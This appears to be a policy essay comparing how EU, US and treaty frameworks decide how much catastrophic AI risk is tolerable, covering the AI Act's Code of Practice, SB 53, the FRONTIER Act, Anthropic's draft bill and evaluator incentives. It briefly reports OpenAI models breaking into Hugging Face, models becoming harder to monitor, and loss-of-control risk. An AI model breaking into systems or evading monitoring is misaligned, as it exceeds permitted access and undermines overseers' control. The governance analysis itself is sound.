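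A company that follows harmonised standards benefits from a legal presumption that it complies with the Act, which the Code cannot provide. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service keeps up to date.

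The same bodies are years behind on standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. If they write standards for general-purpose models, engineers, many of them from industry, may have to decide what acceptable risk means. Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard, but the Commission decides whether to act on the objection.

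### Each company decides what is acceptable

Under the Code, a company may release a model only if the systemic risks are "acceptable". Samwald and colleagues set out how it should decide:

1. For each risk, the company defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
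3. It justifies why using the tiers in this way ensures that the risks are acceptable.
4. It tests the model, estimates the risks and applies the criteria with a safety margin, which must allow for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that fail.
5. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again, or it restricts or withdraws the model.

The procedure is careful but partly circular. The company must show that its criteria keep the risk at an acceptable level, but those criteria are the only definition of that level. The company must also define a risk tier above the model's current one, but this helps little because it can add a higher tier whenever its models improve.

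METR's sample template for such a document, apparently written for an earlier draft of the Code, describes an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safety and security measures. The sample tier for cyberattacks describes a model that can carry out sophisticated attacks on its own. Developers can adapt the wording. A reader could learn from it which ability worries a company, but not how much risk the company thinks would remain after the safeguards.

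Companies may also express their estimates in words. Samwald and colleagues list "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high" as an acceptable format, alongside one that uses percentages and damage in euros. In the invented example of a model that might help make a biological weapon, the risk was 47 in 10,000 a year when the test found the ability. Three companies with such a model could describe the remaining risk in the same words while accepting very different amounts of it.

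| Yearly risk the company accepts | Share of the risk its safeguards must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 79% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% |

All three could call a catastrophe unlikely, and the first could release the model with much weaker safeguards than the third. The AI Office could reject the first company's criteria only if it had its own view of how much risk is too much.

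The Act uses a similar formula for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires the developer to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who decides this. For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, the developer checks its own compliance, so in practice the developer judges first and a national authority may disagree later. The omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, mainly because the standards were late.

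Lawmakers borrowed the phrase from product safety. Makers of medical devices have long had to judge whether the residual risk of a scanner or an implant is acceptable, and the usual international standard lets them set the criteria. This works reasonably well for medical devices because an outside body examines the riskier ones before they go on sale, hospitals report failures, and the patient who bears the risk usually gets the benefit. All three conditions hold less for an AI model that might help somebody attack strangers.

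### The case for leaving it to the companies

When Parliament and the Council negotiated the Act, no company or government could reliably estimate the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe. Writing a probability into the Act might have forced companies to produce figures nobody believed. The Code instead requires them to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, so a better test at one company should become the standard for the others.

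Developers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but they must do so in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees this as a safeguard because it keeps developers from adjusting the level when a release is near. Koessler and colleagues saw the same advantage in any limit set beforehand. The Code provides this advantage only partly, because companies may update their criteria and could loosen them shortly before a release. They must record how and why they made any update, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

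The Code also requires companies to send the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risk before a release, and to describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must disclose whether outsiders, including governments, influenced the decision. The AI Office can compare these reports and notice if one company accepts risks that its rivals refuse. Over time it could use that knowledge to set a common limit on acceptable risk, much as a court builds up a rule from individual cases. This is the best argument for the EU's approach, and it depends on the AI Office being able to tell a good justification from a bad one.

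The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion therefore risks a fine of at most €600 million.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. The omnibus urges the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent experts, within budget limits. A small team can read the companies' reports, but it would struggle to repeat their tests on every major model.

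The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk, it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of the reported questions was about how much risk the companies accept.

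Much of what the AI Office knows still comes from the companies. According to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, joined by two members of Parliament and several researchers, warned that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results.

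The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains who inside a company should oversee risks, own them, monitor them and provide assurance that the system works, and it includes a checklist. Clear responsibilities make it easier to find out who accepted a risk, but they don't help that person decide whether to accept it.

### The case that nobody made the political choice

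Under the court's test in the sea patrols case, a society's tolerance for catastrophe looks like an essential element, because setting it means weighing the interests of people who want useful models soon against those of people who would suffer an attack. If the Act had let the Commission choose between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, opponents could have argued that the legislature had delegated a decision it had to make itself. If an agency had been given that choice, they could have raised a similar objection under the *Meroni* principle. Neither rule clearly applies to the Act, because each company makes the choice first and the Commission only reviews it. EU law limits the delegation of political choices to officials much more strictly than it limits laws that leave those choices to the firms they regulate.

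The Act aims to promote the uptake of AI and support innovation while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, but it does not rank these aims. By contrast, the Bank of England must also support growth, but only "subject to" price stability. The AI Office has no comparable instruction for judging a model that would speed up medical research but also make a biological attack slightly more likely.

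Lack of knowledge does not fully excuse this, because legislators could have ranked the aims, fixed a level of severity or set the burden of proof without a reliable estimate of any model's risk. The Code partly addresses severity by naming four risks, and the burden of proof by asking companies for a justification. But it is voluntary, and experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. The burden shifts to the Commission if it wants to order new safeguards based on its own evaluation, because the Act requires that evaluation to have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A company that is unsure whether its model is safe might fail the Code's test, but the AI Office could not order it to do more just because the Office was also unsure.

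The need for speed is a good reason to keep tests and safeguards out of the statute, but a weaker reason to leave out the risk tolerance. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position, which it had already agreed with the Council, on 16 June 2026, and the amendments were in force by the end of July. Since the legislature was able to postpone duties in eight months, it could also revise a limit on risk when the evidence changed.

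The Commission could legally supply part of what is missing. If it found the Code inadequate, the Act would let it write common rules for systemic risk through an implementing act. National officials would vote on those rules in committee. Parliament could not veto them, even if they limited the probability of mass deaths, although it can veto a change to the computing threshold, the number of calculations that brings a model under the rules. Opponents could also challenge such a limit in court by arguing that it is an essential element of the law.

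An amendment to the Act would avoid that problem. Parliament and the Council could have made one in the omnibus, which they used for some plainly political choices, including a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. They amended Articles 50 and 56 but not Articles 51 to 55, which contain the rules on classifying models and the duties to manage systemic risk. The omnibus was meant to simplify the law, so the decision to leave those articles unchanged is weak evidence that the legislators approved of how companies were setting their own risk tolerance.

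## Legislators, agencies and private evaluators in the United States

The U.S. laws on catastrophic AI risk, passed by California, New York and later Illinois, let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, as EU law does. Congress has passed no such law, but several federal proposals would move the decision to an agency, a court or a licensed private firm. The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Anthropic has drafted a rival bill. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, and in September the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) sketched a new federal agency.

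| | Who defines the harm | Who decides what risk is tolerable | Who writes the standards | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The legislature | Each developer | Each developer | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | The legislature | Each developer | Each developer | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress | Congress supplies a formula, which officials and private evaluators apply | An Under Secretary of Commerce sets minimums, and evaluators propose methods | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review |
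| Anthropic's draft | Congress | A federal court, case by case | Developers and evaluators | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| ARI's blueprint | Congress lists five kinds of risk | A regulator, which may not reduce the margin of safety | The regulator | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
| Sunstein's commission | Left open | The commission, perhaps weighing costs and benefits | The commission | The commission, in emergencies |

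None of the six gives a number for the tolerated probability of harm, though four use California's severity threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

### State laws that enforce the companies' own promises

SB 53 places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation but cannot stop a release. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did.

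Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises that fewer than 1 percent of jailbreak attempts will succeed, while another promises "appropriate" protection. If 3 percent succeed against both, only the first has clearly broken its promise. The law still does some good, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

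New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Companies would have first judged for themselves what was unreasonable, but a court could have disagreed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to replace most of it, including the ban, with language from California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

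In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would also have banned models posing an unreasonable risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the state bills and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

### The FRONTIER Act weighs risks against benefits

The FRONTIER Act goes further than the state laws because it defines what a developer's safeguards have to achieve. They are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The bill does not spell out the arithmetic, but on the simplest reading the safeguards are good enough when

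B > p × D

where B is the value of the model's benefits in a year, p is the yearly chance that it causes a catastrophe, and D is the damage the catastrophe would do. The highest tolerated chance is then B ÷ D. For an imaginary model with benefits of $10 billion a year, the formula gives these limits:

| Damage from the catastrophe | Highest yearly chance allowed |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | No limit |
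| $1 trillion | 1 in 100 |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

A catastrophe that barely met the bill's definition could happen every year without outweighing the benefits. The formula is as strict as the earlier illustrative limit of one in 10,000 only when the damage approaches the world's yearly output.

It is reasonable to accept more risk from a more useful technology, as people do with cars, but the formula compares only totals, so it doesn't account for whether the victims share in the benefits. A model can also pass without cheap precautions. If the imaginary model's expected damage were $4 billion a year and a $10 million safeguard would halve it, the model would pass without the safeguard, even though the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule would require it.

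The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains that the June discussion draft left the meaning of "acceptable" risk to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), working with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. CAISI would have had goal independence in much the sense that the Federal Reserve has it. The July bill replaced that arrangement with the weighing of benefits against risk, so Congress would at least be choosing the formula.

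Under the bill, private firms would make most of the judgments about risk. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private evaluator with a federal licence. To get a licence, the evaluator proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security decides whether they are adequate. The evaluator then reports at least every six months. After each report, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the evaluator has seven more days to judge whether that is enough. The bill fines developers that skip these steps or withhold information. It does not fine a developer that completes every step but whose fixes are still inadequate, although the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

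Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard while letting evaluators compete on methods. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likewise prefers licensing to writing detailed technical standards into law. Both are right that test methods become outdated too quickly to be written into a statute. But evaluators who share a standard could still allow different amounts of risk. An evaluator that values a model's benefits at $50 billion a year would tolerate five times as much risk as one that values them at $10 billion.

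The Under Secretary could remove such differences by setting minimum requirements for assessments, possibly including a maximum probability of harm. This would leave the country's risk tolerance to an official whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints and whom the bill does not require the Senate to confirm.

Some smaller clauses also affect the accepted risk. The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only Congress could lower it as algorithms improve.

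The bill also partly sets the baseline. It excludes information that people can already find in similar form, unless the source is another foundation model, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a rival's chatbot. Another clause weakens this rule by covering help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that anything a rival's free model provides is publicly available, and a court would have to decide which clause prevails.

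To block a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. The test is therefore less demanding than it sounds, since a model that poses such a chance today would seem to qualify even if any attack is years away. Benefits are not part of the test, so the Secretary could block a model that had satisfied its evaluator, or decline to block one that had not.

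A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, and could then ask a court to overturn a final order as arbitrary or unlawful. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

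### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in October 2026, after the company had circulated it privately among lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk exceeded California's severity threshold, was foreseeable and imminent, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order.

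Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Judges would therefore set the country's risk tolerance one model at a time. If the evidence pointed to a yearly chance of one in 1,000, one judge might block the model and another might not. Under the FRONTIER Act, both judges would ask only whether the Secretary had made a reasoned and lawful decision.

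The draft tells the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. His objection is only partly fair, because the department would have to prove a catastrophic risk to win, but the instruction could still change the outcome of a close case.

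Other objections are harder to answer. Evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim points out that because the draft would also override state laws on catastrophic AI risk, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Congress would have complete control of the goal, but no expert body could adjust the means. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research than the FRONTIER Act.

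In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argued for giving courts a role in enforcement because it worried that agencies would have too much discretion. It suggested that an agency should have to sue to obtain remedies and should treat equally capable models alike. The company had some reason to worry, since that month the Commerce Department used export controls to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models. LawAI called the government's action a de facto licensing regime and concluded that Congress urgently needed to legislate.

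But the June framework listed court enforcement as one option among several. It also proposed published standards for evaluators and a possible licensing system. It opposed overriding state laws unless the federal rules were at least as rigorous as its own strongest measures, a condition the leaked draft hardly meets. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested future proposals would address some of the other problems.

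### Proposals for a stronger regulator

ARI would give a federal regulator most of the decisions that the FRONTIER Act gives to evaluators. The regulator would set minimum standards for how developers' frameworks address weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies from the start. Private evaluators might later help check whether a developer follows its framework. ARI would never let them decide whether the framework is good enough, because it regards that as a question of public policy.

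The regulator could relax a technical rule if science had made it unnecessary, but could never reduce the public's margin of safety. This would prevent the slow loosening that happens when companies revise their own frameworks. It would also make the regulator's starting point very important, and that starting point would come partly from the companies' published commitments, which were not derived from any stated limit on risk. If most people later wanted to accept slightly more danger in return for much better medicine, the regulator would have to refuse until Congress changed the law.

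ARI would also put the burden of proof on the developer when it disagrees with the regulator about whether a safeguard is adequate. The developer should stop work on the model until they settle the dispute. For emergency orders, the burden would fall on the government. The orders would lapse after 72 hours unless officials went to court, where the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so legislators would have to decide at least once whether they approved of the amount of risk the regulator had been allowing.

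In a list of tentative notes, Sunstein proposes a commission of perhaps five members with the power to write rules, demand reports, impose fines and issue emergency orders. He is unsure whether it should license models. Its rules might generally have to take account of costs and benefits, as Congress would specify "in a sentence or two". Those sentences could set a value for each life saved, for instance, or a ratio of cost to benefit above which the commission may not require a precaution.

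### How much of the choice Congress may hand over

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Under the *nondelegation doctrine*, Congress may let an agency make rules only if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking such a principle only twice, both times in 1935.

The doctrine came up again in 1980, in a case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The law required it to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". A majority of the justices rejected the new limit, but for different reasons. Justice Stevens, writing for four of them, held that OSHA first had to show that the old limit left a significant risk. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of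 dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in 1,000 chance of death from breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA later used one in 1,000 over a working life as a benchmark, so his example became something close to a risk threshold. In 1987, with better evidence, the agency adopted the limit of 1 part per million again.

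William Rehnquist, then an associate justice, voted with Stevens but thought the law was unconstitutional. He argued that Congress had avoided the hardest question, whether the government should ever accept some future deaths because preventing them would cost too much. He called the feasibility standard a "legislative mirage", since members who disagreed about costs could each see in it what they wanted. In his view, Congress, not the Secretary of Labor, had to decide how much safety was worth paying for. His reasoning resembles Debelle and Fischer's, but no other justice joined his opinion.

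The Court has since moved further from Rehnquist's position. In 2001 it upheld a law requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". Justice Scalia wrote that the Court had never required Congress to specify how much of a regulated harm is too much.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much telephone companies must pay into it, and the law requires only that the amount be "sufficient". The challengers wanted Congress to set a rate or a maximum. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the word "sufficient" already barred the FCC from collecting too little or too much. Justice Kagan pointed out that a numerical cap could satisfy the challengers' rule even if it was too high to have any effect. Similarly,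 a law that set a numerical limit on AI risk would offer little protection if it tolerated a one in two chance of catastrophe.

Under these rulings, the FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits against risk would very probably survive a challenge. The bill also addresses Rehnquist's question by allowing large enough benefits to justify some chance of mass death. American courts thus permit Congress to set a tolerated risk but do not require it to. The EU's rule on "essential elements" is stricter, at least as written.

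American legislators also lack the veto that the European Parliament and the Council have over changes to the AI Act's computing threshold. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot reserve such a veto for one or both chambers. To cancel a regulation, Congress has to pass a bill, which the president can veto. A president who favours a looser standard can therefore usually keep it unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override the veto.

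### An agency that the president controls

A central banker can keep interest rates high before an election partly because the government cannot dismiss her for it. Sunstein sees a good argument for protecting an AI commission in the same way but thinks Congress probably lacks the power to do so. From 1935, the Supreme Court let Congress create commissions whose members the president could remove only for a cause such as neglect of duty. According to Sunstein, the Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others.

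The Court had signalled the exception in May 2025, when its order in *Trump v. Wilcox* described the Federal Reserve as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" that follows in the tradition of the country's first national banks. The exception rests on history, so an AI agency could not claim it by showing that politicians face the same temptations over AI as over interest rates. Congress could copy the Federal Reserve's division between goals and means, but probably not the job protection that the division depends on.

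Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to remove commissioners only for good cause. He acknowledges that nobody could enforce the promise. It would be least reliable when commissioners most needed it, for example if they wanted to suspend a popular model a month before an election.

The loss of independent agencies strengthens the case for giving courts a larger role, as Anthropic's draft does. Federal judges serve for life and are among the few officials a president cannot remove. But few of them know much about AI evaluations, and they act only when someone brings a case.

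State legislatures can still create independent commissions, because the Supreme Court's doctrine concerns the president's powers. But the FRONTIER Act would leave such a commission little to do about catastrophic risk, because it would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers in this field. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the Act targets.

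### Regulatory markets

Private regulators are a third option if governments lack expertise and companies lack the public's trust. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed them in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), building on a 2019 paper. The government would choose the outcomes and license private firms to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would compete to find methods that achieve the outcomes at the lowest cost. The government would revoke the licence of any firm that failed to achieve them.

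As with a central bank, the government sets the target and others choose how to meet it, but here competing private firms take the bank's place. This arrangement suits self-driving cars well, because a government could set a maximum number of deaths per billion kilometres and know within a year or two which private regulators had met it.

The government would have almost no catastrophes to count, since even a careless regulator would probably go years without one, and a regulator that oversees only a few models would probably go even longer. Fathom welcomes the government's power under the FRONTIER Act to revoke the licence of an evaluator whose work proves unreliable in practice, but for rare disasters revocation would usually come too late.

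The government could check the regulators' methods instead. It might give each regulator several models whose dangerous abilities it already knows, and see how many of those abilities the regulator finds. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier result, and ARI would have government staff permanently carry out some examinations in every field. Both are sensible, but they require expertise that the government lacked, which was a main reason for turning to private regulators.

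American proposals have adopted the idea only in part. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private regulatory organisations and given the developers they certified some protection from lawsuits. Legislators later replaced these organisations with a state commission. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators can recommend corrections but cannot order them. This limit probably keeps the bill constitutional. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in calculating the needs of the Universal Service Fund because the company only advises and the FCC decides.

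### Who pays the evaluator

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its evaluator. Anthropic's draft would allow the same, provided the fee did not depend on the result. That condition removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the evaluator still has a reason to please the developer, because it hopes to be hired again. An evaluator that expects to keep a $5 million-a-year contract for ten years could lose $50 million by displeasing its client.

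An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives some idea of how much this matters. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 plants over two years. In the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

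The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the payment method. Measurements are also much easier to repeat on a chimney than on an AI model, where two honest evaluators may disagree. But the experiment is good evidence against letting developers pick and pay their own evaluators.

Under ARI's similar proposal, developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, no evaluator could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and evaluators would have to rotate. Once the market had matured, the developer would choose one evaluator for each kind of risk and the government would assign another, so that a lenient report would stand out. Anthropic's June framework also mentions pooled funding and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases to prevent "evaluator shopping".

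ARI and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors also disagree about liability. The bill would make licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few firms might want the work, because a single claim could bankrupt them. ARI would allow limited protection only while government examiners were checking the same models. It argues that evaluators the public relies on should be liable for their negligence.

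Another way to prevent firms from shopping for a lenient evaluator is to have only one. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that oversees more than 3,000 American securities firms. Brokers that deal with the public must generally belong to it and pay its fees, so they cannot switch to another regulator. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision, because a private body may not have final authority.

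FINRA has also had failures. In 2009, a committee of its board concluded that FINRA had missed warnings over several years about Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion through a group of companies that included a FINRA member firm.

An AI version of FINRA would also have far fewer members. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, so no single firm can threaten its budget. If six AI developers paid equal shares, each would provide about 17 percent of the budget, and together they would employ most of the people qualified to work for the regulator. FINRA's goals are also easier to state than a limit on catastrophic risk, because an inspector can count the money missing from a client's account.

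### The White House accord

President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These companies, its six largest American signatories, are about to hire auditors without waiting for Congress. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

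The accord had no dates until the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company must have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that control standards and board reviews are due in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are due. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

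Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain if auditors had to be accredited, but her question is fair given the accord. The dates announced in December concern controls, auditors and boards, and none is a deadline for deciding how much risk the companies may accept.

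## Treaties that set a goal and leave the means to a technical body

An American AI model could cause a catastrophe in countries that have no vote in Congress and no part in the White House accord. A treaty could give those countries a say, but choosing a goal would be more complicated. A legislature can set a risk limit by majority vote, while states that sign a treaty must first agree on how to vote and whether the result binds those that voted against it.

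### Adjusting the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has worked under such rules for decades. It limits chemicals that damage the layer of the atmosphere that blocks most ultraviolet light, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its ultimate objective is to eliminate emissions of these chemicals, taking into account science, cost and the needs of developing countries. The treaty sets percentage limits and deadlines for each group of chemicals, but does not specify a tolerated number of skin cancers.

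Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. The parties can then change the limits on a chemical already listed in the treaty through an *adjustment*. A proposal must reach them six months before they meet, and they may vote on it only if attempts at consensus fail. The change normally takes effect six months after the official notice and binds every party, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

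In 1987 the parties to the Montreal Protocol planned to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they adjusted the protocol to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996 for industrialised countries. The 1992 adjustments, agreed in Copenhagen in November, bound all parties from the following September, according to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. In 2016 the parties decided to limit hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in many products. These gases were not on the protocol's list of controlled substances, so limiting them required an amendment, which the United States did not ratify until 2022.

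The parties also control each chemical's *ozone-depleting potential*, a number that looks purely scientific. It compares the damage done by a tonne of the chemical with that done by a tonne of a standard CFC. A country's limit applies to tonnes multiplied by this potential. Under a limit of 100 units, a country could make 100 tonnes of a chemical with a potential of 1, but 200 tonnes if the parties lowered the potential to 0.5. A mistake could therefore allow more damage under the same limit. The panels advise on these numbers, and the parties change them by the same procedure as the limits. This gives politicians much tighter control than they have over a central bank.

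The voting rule affects whose risk tolerance counts. Originally, an adjustment needed two thirds of the votes, from countries that together consumed at least half of the chemicals, so a few large consumers could block it. In 1990 the parties agreed to an amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, that replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries. If 150 developing and 50 industrialised countries voted, an adjustment would now need 134 votes, including at least 76 from developing countries and 26 from industrialised ones. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power, as the original rule did by consumption, the United States could probably block any change by itself.

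### A temperature goal without a probability

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments undertook to hold global warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Scientists convert these temperatures into a *carbon budget*, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit. In simplified form,

remaining budget = further warming allowed from carbon dioxide ÷ warming per tonne

Suppose carbon dioxide is allowed to cause another 0.27 °C of warming. The best estimate is that each trillion tonnes causes 0.45 °C, which leaves a budget of 600 billion tonnes. But the likely range is 0.27 to 0.63 °C, so the true budget could be anywhere from about 430 billion to a trillion tonnes. A cautious government would plan for the smaller figure.

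The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, therefore attaches a probability to each budget. In 2021 it published these estimates, in billions of tonnes from the start of 2020:

| Chance of staying within the temperature limit | Budget for 1.5 °C | Budget for 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 300 | 900 |
| 67% | 400 | 1,150 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,350 |
| 33% | 650 | 1,700 |
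| 17% | 900 | 2,300 |

The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At that rate, a government that accepts a 50 percent chance of meeting the 1.5 °C limit has five more years of emissions than one that wants an 83 percent chance. As Richard Jeffrey recommended, the scientists report the probabilities and leave others to decide which is high enough.

The parties to the Paris Agreement never decided how likely the world should be to stay within its temperature limits, so others have decided for them. When the IPCC sorted scenarios for its 2022 report, it required a better than 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, but a better than 67 percent chance for 2 °C. Germany's environmental advisers chose a 67 percent chance of staying within 1.75 °C, though neither figure is in the agreement. They used these figures to calculate a national carbon budget, which the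 country's constitutional court relied on in 2021.

The agreement also lets each country choose its own emissions target, and no vote or expert body can correct the targets if their total is too high. An AI treaty could avoid the first problem by stating a probability along with a severity of harm. To avoid the second, the parties would have to divide the permitted risk among themselves, which would probably be as hard as dividing the carbon budget.

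### Each country's own level of protection

According to course materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health preserves each government's right to choose its own level of protection instead of setting a common goal. The agreement also tries to stop governments from abusing that right to shut out foreign competitors. A country must base its rules on a risk assessment and restrict trade no more than its chosen level requires. It also may not demand very different levels of protection in comparable situations if the difference is arbitrary and disguises a barrier to trade.

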